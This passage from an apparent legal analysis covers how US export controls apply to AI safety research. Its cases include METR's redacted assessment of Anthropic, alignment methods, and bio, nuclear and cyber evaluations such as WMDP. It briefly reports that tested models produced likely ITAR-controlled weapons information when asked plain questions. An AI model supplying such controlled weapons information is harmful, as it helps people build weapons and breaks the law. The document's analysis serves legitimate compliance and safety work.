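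A reviewer may remove facts the company gave the team, such as the number of layers in a secret model. Removing a circuit the team discovered (a group of the model's components that work together) would restrict a result. Interpretability findings often mix supplied facts with discoveries, because a description of a circuit may reveal how the company built the model. BIS has no example that resembles this.

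A company's right to refuse publication is probably enough to make unapproved work subject to the EAR, even if the company has approved every paper for years, because the laser answer depends on what the review is intended to allow. A long record of approvals would still help show that the company ordinarily publishes such results.

**Is an embargo a restriction?** A company may clear a paper but hold it until the model it describes launches. Before 2016, a delay for proprietary reasons disqualified research from the exclusion. The rule no longer contains the words "or delay", which helps the company, but paragraph (b) still allows only a "temporary delay" for patent review and has no similar allowance for product launches. A short embargo with a fixed date is probably safe, but an open-ended one looks much more like withholding the paper.

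**When does research become product development?** The BIS *Deemed Exports FAQs* still contrast fundamental research with industrial development and product use, although the 2016 definition dropped those words. Engineers might use an interpretability tool to fix a commercial model in the same week that the tool's inventors write a paper about it. The regulation doesn't exclude research for having useful results, so work on the tool should qualify if the team is free to publish it and intends to. But BIS maintains that the new definition has the same scope as the directive's, so the agency might be able to argue otherwise.

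### A published finding and a private recipe

Suppose another company team discovers a training method that makes a model less likely to deceive its users. The team publishes the finding and the test results, but the company withholds the mixture of data, the settings and the order of the training stages.

Once the finding is published, it is no longer subject to the EAR, but the secret recipe still is to the extent that it is technology or software. The finding's status before publication is less clear. According to the BIS FAQs, research is not fundamental when a company restricts publication of its outcome "or restricts the publication of the methods used". BIS makes the same point in its guidance on biological research. On a strict reading, keeping the recipe secret disqualifies the whole project, so the team couldn't rely on section 734.8 to share even the finding before publication.

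The other reading assesses each part of the project separately. Paragraph (b) treats results as intended for publication "to the extent that" the researchers are free to publish them, which makes little sense if one secret part disqualifies the whole project. The FAQs also confirm that when researchers leave something out for security reasons, only the omitted part becomes subject to the EAR. The best argument for the strict reading is that the FAQs don't repeat this under the heading of proprietary research, but they go on to apply the same principle to decisions to restrict publication "regardless of the source of the decision".

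The second reading fits the regulation better and is more likely to be right. A cautious company could avoid relying on that reading by publishing the finding before discussing it with outsiders, but it would still have to keep the recipe out of those discussions.

### An evaluation with an agency veto

Suppose a US agency pays a laboratory to test whether a model can help plan a cyberattack, and the agreement lets the agency block publication. BIS gives this kind of veto as an example of a "specific national security control". Other examples are limits on which foreigners may take part or see results before publication. A general reminder that export laws exist is not such a control.

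Under Note 3 to paragraph (b), the results of government-funded research subject to the veto can still qualify once the researchers have satisfied all the controls and are free to publish. The exclusion applies if the agency approves the paper, but any technology or software in results it blocks is subject to the EAR, even if unclassified. One commenter on the 2016 rule argued that classification was the only permissible way to restrict government-funded research. BIS called this "incorrect" and said it could control unclassified technology too.

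What the laboratory may share while the agency is deciding is less clear. The BIS FAQs discuss a Defense Department contract that gives the department ninety days to review papers and a say over which foreign nationals join the project. BIS tells the researchers that if they follow these controls they "need not be concerned about violating the EAR". That suggests they could share interim results with a foreign colleague whom the department had approved. But Note 3 also requires them to be free to publish, which they aren't while the department can refuse permission.

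BIS probably intended the permissive answer. A former section of the EAR allowed exports that were consistent with the contract's controls, and BIS wrote in 2016 that it had moved the substance of that section into Note 3. Researchers who break the controls can't rely on that answer and could face penalties under the EAR as well as the contract.

If an agreement involves no government money, Note 3 doesn't clearly apply. Note 2 covers research "voluntarily subjected" to US government review, and treats it as intended for publication when its release is consistent with that review. A company that signs a testing agreement by choice could plausibly rely on Note 2. Neither note mentions foreign governments. If a British agency can veto publication, the researchers have accepted a restriction that no special provision covers, and the results are probably subject to the EAR until the agency lifts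 it.

### METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic

A report from November 2026 shows how mixed a single piece of safety research can be. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the main published estimate, which is that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the increase to AI's contribution to the research.

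According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to state its highest-level conclusions freely, to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and to say whether its findings depended on them. It also added a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

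The published conclusions and the table are outside the EAR. They may never have been technology, because a rival can't build a better model just from knowing that Anthropic's progress has doubled. The redacted evidence is unpublished, so it isn't excluded in the same way. Anthropic's reason for removing it suggests that some of it would help another company develop models, which brings it closer to the EAR's definition of technology. But that definition covers only information that is necessary for development, and useful information isn't always necessary. If some of the evidence does meet the definition, METR can't treat it as fundamental research, because Anthropic has kept it proprietary.

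METR's own draft was probably in a similar position before Anthropic finished its review. Anthropic could remove "any non-public information", which included METR's unpublished findings as well as the information Anthropic had supplied. So any technology in the draft would have been subject to the EAR until Anthropic cleared it, including technology in passages that were later published in full.

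METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, describes the access Anthropic gave METR to a private version of the risk report and to extensive other non-public data. This material was an input to METR's research, so METR's plan to publish its conclusions couldn't exclude it from the EAR. If it contained controlled technology, Anthropic would have had to consider the nationality of every METR researcher who saw it.

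## Would unpublished safety research need a licence?

Unpublished safety research usually doesn't need a licence, because the parts of the control list that deal with computers have no entry for the methods safety teams develop. An unpublished alignment method is therefore normally EAR99, and researchers can send it to most of the world without a licence. They need one if the method is closely tied to advanced chips, or if BIS restricts the recipient, destination or intended use.

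### What the control list covers

eCFR's *The Commerce Control List* gives the list as of 12 August 2026, along with BIS's instructions for classifying an item. The exporter picks a category and a product group from the item's general character, checks the entries for military and spacecraft items, and then works through the rest of the group. A written alignment method belongs in Category 4 (computers), group E (technology), and its code belongs in group D (software).

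Neither Category 4 nor the technology entries in Category 3 (electronics) describe methods for alignment training, interpretability, monitoring or evaluation. Morrison Foerster's summary of the November 2026 rule mentions no new entry for them. ECCN 4E091, which BIS has removed, covered only a model's weights, not methods for training or studying a model.

Several entries sound relevant until one reads the details.

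| Entry | What it covers | Why most safety work falls outside it |
|---|---|---|
| 4A004 | "Neural computers", devices whose hardware adjusts connections as a brain does | A neural network normally runs on ordinary chips |
| 4D993.a | Software that uses mathematics to prove or validate programs of more than 500,000 source-code instructions | Most evaluations test a model's behaviour and prove nothing about source code |
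| 4D993.b | Software that generates source code from live data supplied by listed sensors | AI coding tools mostly work from text |
| 5A001.j | Systems that search and map people's communications across a national-scale internet network | A misuse monitor reads the traffic of one AI service |
| 3E905 | Technology for making chips with gate-all-around transistors, a recent design | A training method produces a model, not a chip |

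Of these, 4D993.a is the most likely to cover a safety team's work. If a team builds a tool to prove that AI-written programs above the size threshold have no security holes, the entry covers the tool, and 4E992 covers the know-how for building it. BIS controls both only for anti-terrorism reasons, so exports to only a few destinations need a licence. It is less clear whether 4D993.a covers a tool that proves something about a neural network. The network's source code may be a few thousand lines long, while its behaviour comes from billions of weights. Weights aren't source-code instructions in any ordinary sense, so the better reading is that the entry doesn't cover the tool.

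Entry 3E905 expressly includes "process recipes", meaning the conditions and parameters for one step in making a chip. BIS can evidently list a recipe when it wants to, but it has no similar entry for the data mixture and settings used to train a model.

The entries for military items take priority over the others. One of them, 3E611, covers technology required for certain military electronics, including computers specially designed for a military application. A team that adapts a monitoring method to such a computer should check that entry and the State Department's arms rules first.

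### Technology for advanced chips and computers

The entries closest in substance are 3E001 and 4E001. The first covers technology for developing or producing listed electronics, including the advanced AI chips in ECCN 3A090. The second covers technology for developing, producing or using listed computers, including the machines in 4A090 that contain those chips. Entries 4D001 and 4D090 cover software specially designed or modified for developing or producing such computers. BIS began its current series of controls on advanced computing in October 2022, as its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) recounts.

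These entries cover only technology that is "required" for the listed item, under the list's General Technology Note. The EAR defines this as the portion peculiarly responsible for the performance or function that BIS controls. The EAR's definition of technology also uses the word "necessary", so Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) isn't quite right to treat "required" as the EAR's substitute for that word in the statute. A team has to ask whether its information is necessary for developing, producing or using some item, and then whether it is required for an item on the list.

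Most alignment methods fail the second test. An interpretability tool may need many advanced chips to run, but it isn't needed to design or manufacture those chips, and its code isn't specially designed for producing them.

The rules are less clear about advice on operating the hardware. Entry 4E001 excludes technology for the "use" of computers in 4A090, so tips for running experiments on them don't fall under that part of the entry. But the exclusion doesn't apply to 4A003, an older entry for high-performance computers, and some machines may meet both descriptions. 4E001 could therefore cover detailed instructions for installing and repairing one. An alignment method that works on any computer able to run the model is not specific to either kind of machine.

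The controls mainly overlap with safety research on the chips themselves. Some researchers want to build monitoring into AI chips, so that an inspector could check where a chip is or what its owner has trained on it. A detailed unpublished design for this could well be technology required for developing a chip in 3A090. Under the General Technology Note, it would then stay controlled even if the researchers tried it out on a cheaper, unlisted chip.

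Whether that design needs a licence depends heavily on the destination country. The November 2026 rule restored licence requirements for exports of advanced computing items and related software and technology to countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which include China. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also extended the requirements to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for some recipients headquartered in the US. A team that wants to send its chip design to a university in Singapore therefore probably needs a licence now. It could avoid needing one by publishing the design, since the published-information exclusion has no exception for chips.

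### When an unlisted method needs a licence

For an EAR99 method, the restrictions on destinations, recipients and uses matter more than the control list.

The embargoes are the simplest of these, although the position on Syria has changed. BIS still groups Syria with countries that support terrorism. But in September 2025 it created a licence exception, Syria Peace and Prosperity, that authorises exports of EAR99 items there, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). A team can now use the exception to send an unlisted alignment method to a university in Damascus, provided that no prohibited user or use is involved, but not to one in Tehran or Havana.

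The Entity List is more likely to affect safety researchers because it includes universities, and it can require a licence even for EAR99 items. According to Miller & Chevalier, BIS added 143 organisations to the list in 2025 and none in the first half of 2026.

Checking the name isn't always enough. Cadence Design Systems, an American maker of chip-design software, sold to a Chinese customer called Central South CAD Center. BIS alleged that Cadence had "reason to know" that the name was an alias of the National University of Defense Technology, which is on the Entity List. Cadence's lawyers identified warning signs and worked to end the relationship, but the company then exported to another associated organisation. In July 2025 it admitted 61 violations and pleaded guilty to a criminal charge, and the combined penalties and forfeitures came to $140 million. A lab that gets a request from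 an unfamiliar Chinese institute should therefore check its address, staff and connections.

Ownership will also matter if the suspended rule on companies at least half owned by listed organisations takes effect. Universities seldom have owners in this sense, so the rule would probably affect companies spun off from listed universities more than universities themselves.

Part 744 of the EAR, which BIS's *Control Policy* (2024) reproduces, also restricts exports based on how the recipient will use them. It covers certain nuclear uses, rockets and unmanned aircraft, chemical and biological weapons, and nuclear propulsion at sea. These rules can apply to EAR99 items if the exporter knows about the use, which under the EAR includes being aware that it is highly probable.

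A method that makes AI agents follow instructions more reliably could help an engineer who uses agents to design missiles. A general worry that any good method might be used this way doesn't count as knowledge, but a researcher probably does have knowledge if a collaborator emails them and mentions testing the method on missile guidance.

Section 744.22 covers military-intelligence users and uses in China, Russia and several other countries, and it can apply to any item subject to the EAR. It also lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence because the risk of diversion is unacceptable. The Commerce Department relied partly on that power in its June 2026 letter about two Claude models. The new section 744.24, on data centres that serve Chinese companies, covers only listed chips and computers and their associated software and technology, so it does not cover an unlisted alignment method.

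### Help from US persons

Section 744.6 restricts what people do as well as what they send. According to eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"*, a US person needs a licence to support any of the following.

| Activity or recipient | Where the restriction applies |
|---|---|
| Nuclear explosive devices | Every country outside a list of exempt countries |
| Missiles | Countries in groups D:4 and E:2 |
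| Chemical or biological weapons | Everywhere |
| A whole plant for making certain chemical-weapons ingredients | Countries outside the Australia Group, which coordinates chemical and biological export controls |
| Military intelligence | Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and countries in groups E:1 and E:2 |

BIS added the military-intelligence restriction in a January 2021 rule (reprinted on GovInfo) because ECRA directs the government to control Americans' work for foreign military-intelligence services. The restriction's country list doesn't exactly match the arms-embargo group. BIS removed Cambodia from that group in February 2026, but section 744.6 still listed Cambodia in August.

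For this purpose, anyone physically in the United States is a US person, so the section also applies to a Canadian researcher in San Francisco. "Support" includes performing any contract, service or employment that the person knows "may assist or benefit" one of these uses or users. It also includes moving items between two foreign countries, or helping someone else do so, even when the items aren't subject to the EAR.

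Publishing the research therefore does not remove the need for a licence. Section 744.6 exempts published information and fundamental research from a separate set of limits, on helping factories in China and some other countries make advanced chips, but it has no equivalent exemption for the activities in the table. For example, an American who gives a week-long course on published interpretability methods to a Chinese military-intelligence unit is providing a service, and needs a licence even if every slide is already online.

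The section probably doesn't apply to posting the slides publicly, because that isn't a service to anyone in particular and doesn't fit easily within the rest of the definition.

Permission is hard to get because no licence exception applies to the four weapons-related rows, and BIS must refuse an application if the support would make a material contribution. For military intelligence, BIS applies a presumption of denial. BIS can also notify a specific person that an activity needs a licence, and can do so orally if it follows up in writing within two working days. Lack of notice from BIS does not excuse a violation.

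### Sharing a method with three universities

Suppose a company lab in California has written an internal paper, with code attached, on its method for training models to admit mistakes more often. The lab has decided not to publish for now, so neither the published-information exclusion nor the fundamental research exclusion applies. It checks that the method isn't required for any listed chip, computer or program, and classifies the paper and code as EAR99. It wants to share them with a British university and two Chinese universities, one of which is on the Entity List.

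The lab can send everything to the British university without a licence, because Britain isn't under embargo, the university isn't on the list, and the lab knows of no weapons or military-intelligence use. But the method remains subject to the EAR after it arrives. If the British group forwards it to the listed Chinese university, that is a re-export and may need a US licence. The lab should mention this in its covering email, because a British professor might not expect American law to apply to an email from Leeds to China.

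The unlisted Chinese university doesn't need a licence merely because it is in China. The US arms embargo affects how BIS treats many listed items, but it doesn't create a general licence requirement for EAR99 technology. The lab still has to find out whom it is dealing with, for example by checking the group's funders, its recent papers, and whether the university's name or address matches an alias or address of a listed organisation. If the lab finds nothing of concern, it can send the method. If the group works for a military-intelligence agency, the lab needs a licence, even though the university isn't on the Entity List and the method isn't on the control list.

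Whether the lab needs a licence to share its work with the listed university depends on the university's Entity List entry. If the entry covers all items subject to the EAR, as many do, the lab needs a licence to share the paper or the code, or to explain the method on a video call. If all three universities join the same call, the lab needs a licence to discuss unpublished details, even though it wouldn't need one to discuss them with the British group alone.

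The lab and the listed university can still do some joint work. The lab can discuss its published papers with the university, as long as section 744.6 doesn't apply. It can also receive the university's results, since receiving information isn't an export. If the lab decides to publish the method in a joint paper, the provision for drafts in section 734.7 lets it send the manuscript to its co-authors, including those at the listed university. The lab would still need a licence to share any training settings it doesn't publish.

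### How BIS could control a safety method

The classification of alignment methods as EAR99 could change quickly. BIS can add an entry to the control list, put an item in a temporary category or tell one company by letter that it needs a licence.

In ECRA, Congress required the President to run a continuing interagency process to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security (50 U.S.C. § 4817, 2021). The agencies must consider how far other countries have developed a technology, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and whether the control would limit its spread. They must also allow public comment. As of April 2026, the U.S. Code listed no amendments to the section, *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*.

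Once the process has identified a technology, the Commerce Department must control it. At a minimum, the department must require a licence for exports to countries under a US embargo, including an arms embargo, so China would be covered. It may use interim controls, such as telling one person that an export needs a licence. Mayer Brown reports that the June 2026 letter also cited this power. On a literal reading, the statute allows interim controls only for technology that the process has already identified.

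The statute gives open work some protection. The department can't use section 4817 to control technology described in section 1702(b), a provision of sanctions law that deals partly with publications and other informational materials. It also doesn't have to require a licence for contributions to an industry standard, though it may choose to. This could help a company that brings an unpublished testing method to a standards body.

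The process started in November 2018, when the department invited comments on a very broad list of emerging technologies it might control (MassPoint, 2018). The AI category included neural networks and deep learning, reinforcement learning, computer vision and natural language processing. It didn't list alignment or interpretability, but alignment researchers routinely use reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding some outputs over others), so a control on that subject could have covered much of their work.

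No such control followed. A report from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, criticised the department for taking no further action after two rounds of comments, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls on Emerging and Foundational Technologies Still Not in Place*. BIS can move quickly, however. It later added controls on quantum computers, aerospace technology and chip-making, and put them into effect immediately on national security grounds. It cited the same part of ECRA when it undertook to seek matching international controls.

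BIS controlled one kind of AI software through its temporary category, 0Y521, where the Y stands for the letter of the product group. With the agreement of the Defense and State Departments, BIS may place an unlisted item there if it gives the United States at least a significant military or intelligence advantage, or if foreign policy reasons justify control. The item becomes EAR99 on a stated date unless BIS renews the temporary entry or gives the item a permanent one.

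On 6 January 2020 BIS used the category for software that trains a neural network to analyse satellite images and similar data. It required a licence for every country except Canada. The entry was narrow, because the software had to do all of the following:

- give the user a graphical interface for picking out objects, such as vehicles or houses, as positive and negative examples
- standardise the scale, colour and rotation of the positive examples
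- train the network to detect the object from the examples
- find the object in new images by matching its rotational pattern.

A program with no graphical interface fell outside the entry, even if it met every other criterion. BIS renewed the entry twice, the second time until 6 January 2023. The eCFR still listed the entry in August 2026 but showed no later renewal, so the software has probably been EAR99 since 2023. The temporary category for technology, 0E521, was empty in August 2026.

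Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use 0Y521 for AI models of concern once it has settled on technical thresholds. An alignment method would be harder to describe in a control entry. Companies use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models using people's ratings, to make models both safer and more useful to customers. An entry broad enough to cover the technique would also cover ordinary product development, while a narrow entry like the one for satellite images would be easy to design around. Foreign researchers also publish a good deal of alignment work, which weakens the case that a control would limit its spread.

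## What can a released AI evaluation lawfully contain?

Under the EAR, a released evaluation can contain almost anything unclassified, because its questions, answers and code count as published once anyone can download them. Evaluators have more difficulty with the arms and nuclear rules, which make less allowance for publication, and with material they share before release or withhold. The difficulty is greatest for tests of dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. A correct and detailed answer about producing a dangerous pathogen may well match a control-list entry, whereas an alignment method rarely does.

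### The parts of an evaluation

An AI evaluation usually contains questions or tasks, reference answers for graders, software to run the test, and transcripts of the testers' prompts and the model's replies. The format makes no legal difference. JD Supra's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies* makes this point about datasets under the State Department's arms rules (ITAR), which classify a file by the information in it, regardless of file type. Splitting an unpublished production method into forty multiple-choice questions wouldn't take it outside the rules.

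| Part | When it may contain listed technology or software | When it probably doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Question or task | It reveals one step of a method in order to ask about the next | It asks about general science |
| Reference answer | It gives a correct, specific and unpublished method | It repeats a textbook |
| Transcript | The model, or a tester's prompt, supplies such a method | The model refuses or gives only generalities |
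| Test software | Its authors specially designed it to create or deliver attack tools | It only sends prompts and scores answers |
| Overall score | Hardly ever | Nobody can build anything from a percentage |

Transcripts become more sensitive when experts grade them. A reader with only the transcript may not know whether the model's method would work, but an expert's grade shows whether it would. A team that wants to share its transcripts widely could keep the grades in a separate file.

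### Biology and chemistry

Category 1 of the control list includes certain chemicals, microorganisms and toxins, along with technology for developing or producing them. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) gives proprietary information about producing Nipah virus or ricin as examples of such technology. The ITAR apply instead to biological agents designed or modified for military purposes, and to the related technical data.

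A question about how viruses enter cells is unlikely to be covered by either set of rules. As with chips, the EAR entries cover only technology "required" for the listed item, and knowledge that applies equally to harmless organisms usually doesn't meet that test. A complete laboratory protocol for a listed pathogen is much more likely to be covered.

Many of the best people to write or grade these tests are foreign. Under the EAR, certain biological technology can often be shared without a licence with experts from Australia Group countries, which include Canada, Britain and the EU members. Sharing it with experts from elsewhere usually requires a licence. Licence Exception GOV can help when a foreign government agency is working with the United States or an ally on biodefence or counterproliferation, but only for that government's official use.

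The ITAR are stricter. Their exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia leave out controlled information about biological agents, so a British evaluator would need the State Department's authorisation. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, a first licence from either agency can take a month or more, while a company may have only weeks to finish testing a model. Both agencies can issue authorisations that last several years and cover repeated transfers to named people. These suit a permanent testing team better than an expert hired for one model.

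OpenAI has complained about this publicly. In a letter to the White House, the company's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2025), asked both agencies either to authorise exports for safety work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks in general, or to confirm that companies don't need authorisation.

Testers who are US persons might also worry about section 744.6, which forbids unlicensed support for biological weapons anywhere. Bloomfield and colleagues think that an American who gets a model to describe steps towards a weapon has not assisted in its design, but they want BIS to confirm this. They are probably right, because the section covers support for the design, development, production or use of weapons, and a test meant to prevent misuse supports none of these. The answer could change if the tester knew that a colleague was passing the results to a weapons programme.

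### Nuclear questions and Restricted Data

Unlike evaluations on the other subjects, nuclear evaluations may contain information that is secret by law from the moment it exists. The Atomic Energy Act defines Restricted Data as data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, or the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified it or removed it from the category. The definition doesn't depend on who produced the data, so on a literal reading, a model that derived a secret weapon-design principle from public physics would have produced Restricted Data, even if nobody with a security clearance was involved.

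Posting the answer wouldn't solve this problem, since the EAR's exclusion for published information applies only to unclassified material. Classification also makes grading difficult, because people without clearances may not know whether an answer is right, and those with clearances may disclose a secret just by marking it correct. A company that wants to test detailed weapons knowledge therefore needs the government's help, and may be able to publish only a general conclusion.

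The Energy Department's part 810 rules, which cover technology for reactors and for producing nuclear material, are easier to comply with. They exclude publicly available information and the results of fundamental research, so a test built from published reactor-physics textbooks should fall outside them.

### Cyber evaluations and "intrusion software"

In October 2021 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added controls on certain tools for breaking into computers and monitoring networks, which it revised after public comment in *Information Security Controls* (2022). The EAR define intrusion software, roughly, as software that is specially designed or modified to avoid detection or defeat a device's protections, and that then extracts or alters data or makes a program run instructions supplied from outside.

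ECCN 4D004 covers software specially designed or modified to generate, control or deliver intrusion software, and 4A005 covers systems and equipment for the same purposes. ECCN 4E001.a covers the related technology, and 4E001.c covers technology for developing intrusion software. The entries don't list intrusion software itself.

A program that asks a model about computer security and scores the replies falls outside 4D004. A test in which an AI agent writes an attack and launches it at a practice network is a less clear case. General software for running agents isn't specially designed for attacks, but a module that packages the agent's exploits and delivers them to targets might be. The test's transcript could also contain technology controlled under 4E001.c if it explains how to develop a working exploit that nobody has published.

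A note to 4E001 exempts "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response" from paragraphs a and c, which helps when a test finds a real flaw in someone's software. Vulnerability disclosure means identifying or reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, or analysing it with them, for the purpose of resolving it. Cyber incident response means exchanging necessary information about an incident with the people responsible for dealing with it.

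The carve-out depends on the recipient's role as well as the content. If a model finds an unknown flaw in a widely used program during a test, the evaluators can send the technical details to the program's maintainers without relying on a licence exception for 4E001. Sending the same details to another AI company so that it can compare its own model isn't vulnerability disclosure in this sense, because that company isn't responsible for fixing the flaw. The carve-out exempts the information only from those two paragraphs. The rest of the EAR still applies, so a report to a maintainer in Iran has to comply with the embargo.

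Licence Exception ACE (Authorized Cybersecurity Exports) covers much of what remains, including software outside the carve-out. DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) called the exception "highly fact-specific" and useful for only a narrow subset of transactions. eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, current to August 2026, gives roughly these results for an unpublished cyber evaluation that contains 4D004 software or 4E001 technology.

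| Recipient | Does ACE authorise the transfer? |
|---|---|
| A private testing firm or government institute in Britain | Yes |
| A Chinese citizen working at a private lab in California | Yes, unless she is acting for a government |
| A bank, insurer or hospital in China | Yes, if it isn't acting for a government |
| Any other private company in China | Only for vulnerability disclosure or incident response |
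| A government research institute in China | No |
| Anyone in Iran, or an Iranian citizen working at a lab in California | No |

Even where the table lists "yes," ACE isn't available if the sender knows or has reason to know that someone will use the item to break into or disrupt a system without its owner's permission. An evaluation on the team's own practice network doesn't raise this problem.

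The rules in the second row are surprisingly permissive. ACE generally doesn't let a lab send the tools to an ordinary company in Shanghai, but that restriction has an express exception for deemed exports, so a Chinese engineer in the lab's American office can normally use them. DLA Piper's description seems too pessimistic for an American safety team, which most often transfers tools to its own staff and to testers in allied countries.

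### Building and filtering WMDP

The best-documented attempt to release a test of dangerous knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) describe in *The WMDP Benchmark*. They wanted a public test because the existing ones were private and covered only a few narrow risks. Academics and technical consultants worked out how an attacker might proceed in each subject, then wrote four-choice questions about knowledge the attacker might need. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. The work cost over $200,000.

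The Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark* still lists 4,157 questions, the number in the first release. The later version has 3,668 questions: 1,273 on biosecurity, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Nuclear weapons are not among its subjects, despite the benchmark's name.

Li and colleagues' main safeguard was to ask proxy questions. These cover earlier steps towards dangerous knowledge, neighbouring topics, or single components of it, rather than the most dangerous facts themselves. A model that does badly on them probably lacks the dangerous knowledge too, but a high score doesn't show that a model is dangerous, since it may be unable to combine what it knows into a plan.

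They then filtered the questions in three stages:

- Subject experts flagged any question they considered sensitive, and the team removed it.
- Two further experts checked every biology and chemistry question, because most of the concerns were about those subjects.
- With support from outside lawyers, the team assessed the publication under the EAR and the ITAR.

The third stage checks something the first two can't, because experts looking for sensitive questions judge whether an answer could help an attacker, while export controls depend on whether it contains technology on a list. A biologist might see no danger in a production detail that is on the list, or be alarmed by a combination of published facts that isn't. Li and colleagues describe the dataset as free of export-controlled information, but their account of the filtering omits how many questions they removed and how the lawyers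 reached their view, so another team can copy the procedure but not the legal reasoning.

The EAR wouldn't have required much of this filtering for the public questions, which became published information on release. But the filtering mattered under the ITAR, and it produced a second, private set of questions. The Center for AI Safety reports that the team kept the most hazardous questions out of the release and used them in its experiments. Nobody meant to publish those, so any listed technology they contained stayed subject to the EAR. The paper has co-authors at institutions in India and Japan. Such a team can share a draft of the public questions under the provision for co-authors, but it has to control who sees the excluded ones.

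The proxies also seem to work. Li and colleagues used the benchmark to test unlearning, a way of removing knowledge from a trained model. Their method cut one model's accuracy on the biology questions from 75.3% to 30.7%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The model's score on a general knowledge test fell only from 72.6% to 70.6%. The method also removed knowledge tested by the private questions, although the public release contained none of them. So a team can publish a useful benchmark without publishing its most dangerous questions. But the method was less precise about neighbouring science, and the same model's score on ordinary virology fell from 57.2% to 22.3%.

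Other researchers have since used the public set. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, for example, used WMDP-Bio to test whether removing dangerous material from training data prevents a model from learning it.

### What evaluators release and withhold

WMDP measures knowledge through multiple-choice questions, and newer tests go further. Between June and August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI disclosed that their models often exceeded human experts on biological tasks, according to Bloomfield and colleagues. Anthropic has described tests in which a model designs pathogen sequences and drafts matching laboratory protocols over many steps, and others in which testers hold long conversations with it about weapons. A long transcript from such a test can contain a whole method rather than the single fact in a multiple-choice answer, so the export-control problem has grown as evaluations have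 become more realistic.

In these examples, the companies publish the type of test and the general result, which are safe to release because neither would help anyone produce a pathogen. The companies say less about their safeguards. EleutherAI found that some developers report filtering their training data for safety, as OpenAI did in the model card for its open-weight GPT-OSS models, but that none describe how they filter or how much they remove.

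Outside evaluators withhold details too. The Law Reform Institute, an American legal research group, tested whether public models from four leading US developers could produce ITAR-controlled information. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* reports the main result but omits the categories of weapon involved, to avoid providing "a roadmap for circumventing ITAR restrictions".

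People usually say they withhold evaluation details because of misuse, as here and with WMDP, or competition, as with Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment. Neither reason determines an item's legal status. A team might withhold a list of test topics that contains no technology, which it could still share with any foreign colleague. It might also withhold a transcript that contains listed technology. A release policy with only "public" and "private" settings doesn't distinguish between the two, so the team needs a separate record of which private files it has classified and how.

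### Can a model's output be controlled technology?

An AI model's output can very probably count as controlled information, at least when someone saves it and sends it to a foreign person. An article in Just Security argues that both the EAR and the ITAR define controlled information by what it can be used for. The EAR's definition of technology, for instance, doesn't mention an author. A missile drawing would be just as useful to a foreign army if a model had drawn it. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is a little more cautious, writing that the EAR definition "arguably" covers outputs.

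The Law Reform Institute's tests support the argument. Working with an expert who had classified items for the State Department, the institute asked models plain questions without trying to get around their safeguards. Every model produced information that the ITAR would likely control in at least one category. But nobody tested the answers by building anything. This is a serious gap, because it is hard to call instructions necessary for producing a weapon if they don't work. Support for this view also comes from a small group. Khawam and Schnabel, who wrote about biological evaluations with Bloomfield, both work at the institute.

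Much of the dispute is about who exports when someone abroad types a question into a chatbot. Just Security argues that the developer does, since it decides who may use the model and with what safeguards. The answer depends partly on whether remote use of a model is an export, which Rozenshtein doubts and Mayer Brown calls a novel claim by BIS. Evaluators can mostly set this question aside, because an American tester who emails a transcript to London has sent information abroad in the ordinary way, and it hardly matters whether a person or a model wrote it.

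The Bureau of Industry and Security's newest rule on AI, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), doesn't settle what a released AI evaluation can lawfully contain. Its summary covers chips and the data centres that use them, and doesn't mention model outputs or safety testing.

Under the EAR, whether the facts in an evaluation are already public often determines whether it can lawfully contain them. If a model repeats a production step from an open journal, the step is published information, and including it in a transcript doesn't make it controlled technology. Frontier models are trained largely on public text, so this should mean that many transcripts are not controlled.

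A model can combine scattered facts into a procedure that nobody has published, or fill a gap in the published papers. Bloomfield et al. and Just Security both argue that the combination may be new controlled information. Evaluators could answer that a collection of published facts is still published. That argument works for a list but is weaker for a procedure, because the order of the steps and the choice between alternatives may be what a producer needs. A team should therefore rely less on the exclusion for published information when the model has added more.

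A model's answer also isn't published merely because the model is open to the public. The answer goes to one user, who may be the only person ever to see it. If the team posts the whole transcript, the EAR exclusion will apply to that transcript.

The ITAR's equivalent exclusion, for information in the "public domain", is narrower. It covers information released through particular channels, such as bookshops, libraries and certain open conferences. Unlimited release in other forms qualifies only if a government agency has approved it first. Posting a transcript on a website therefore may not take it outside the ITAR, and could itself be a violation if the transcript contains technical data. A team can protect itself by recording a public source for each reference answer and for any detailed passage in a transcript. If it can't find a source, an export lawyer should review the material before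 the team shares it with foreign colleagues.

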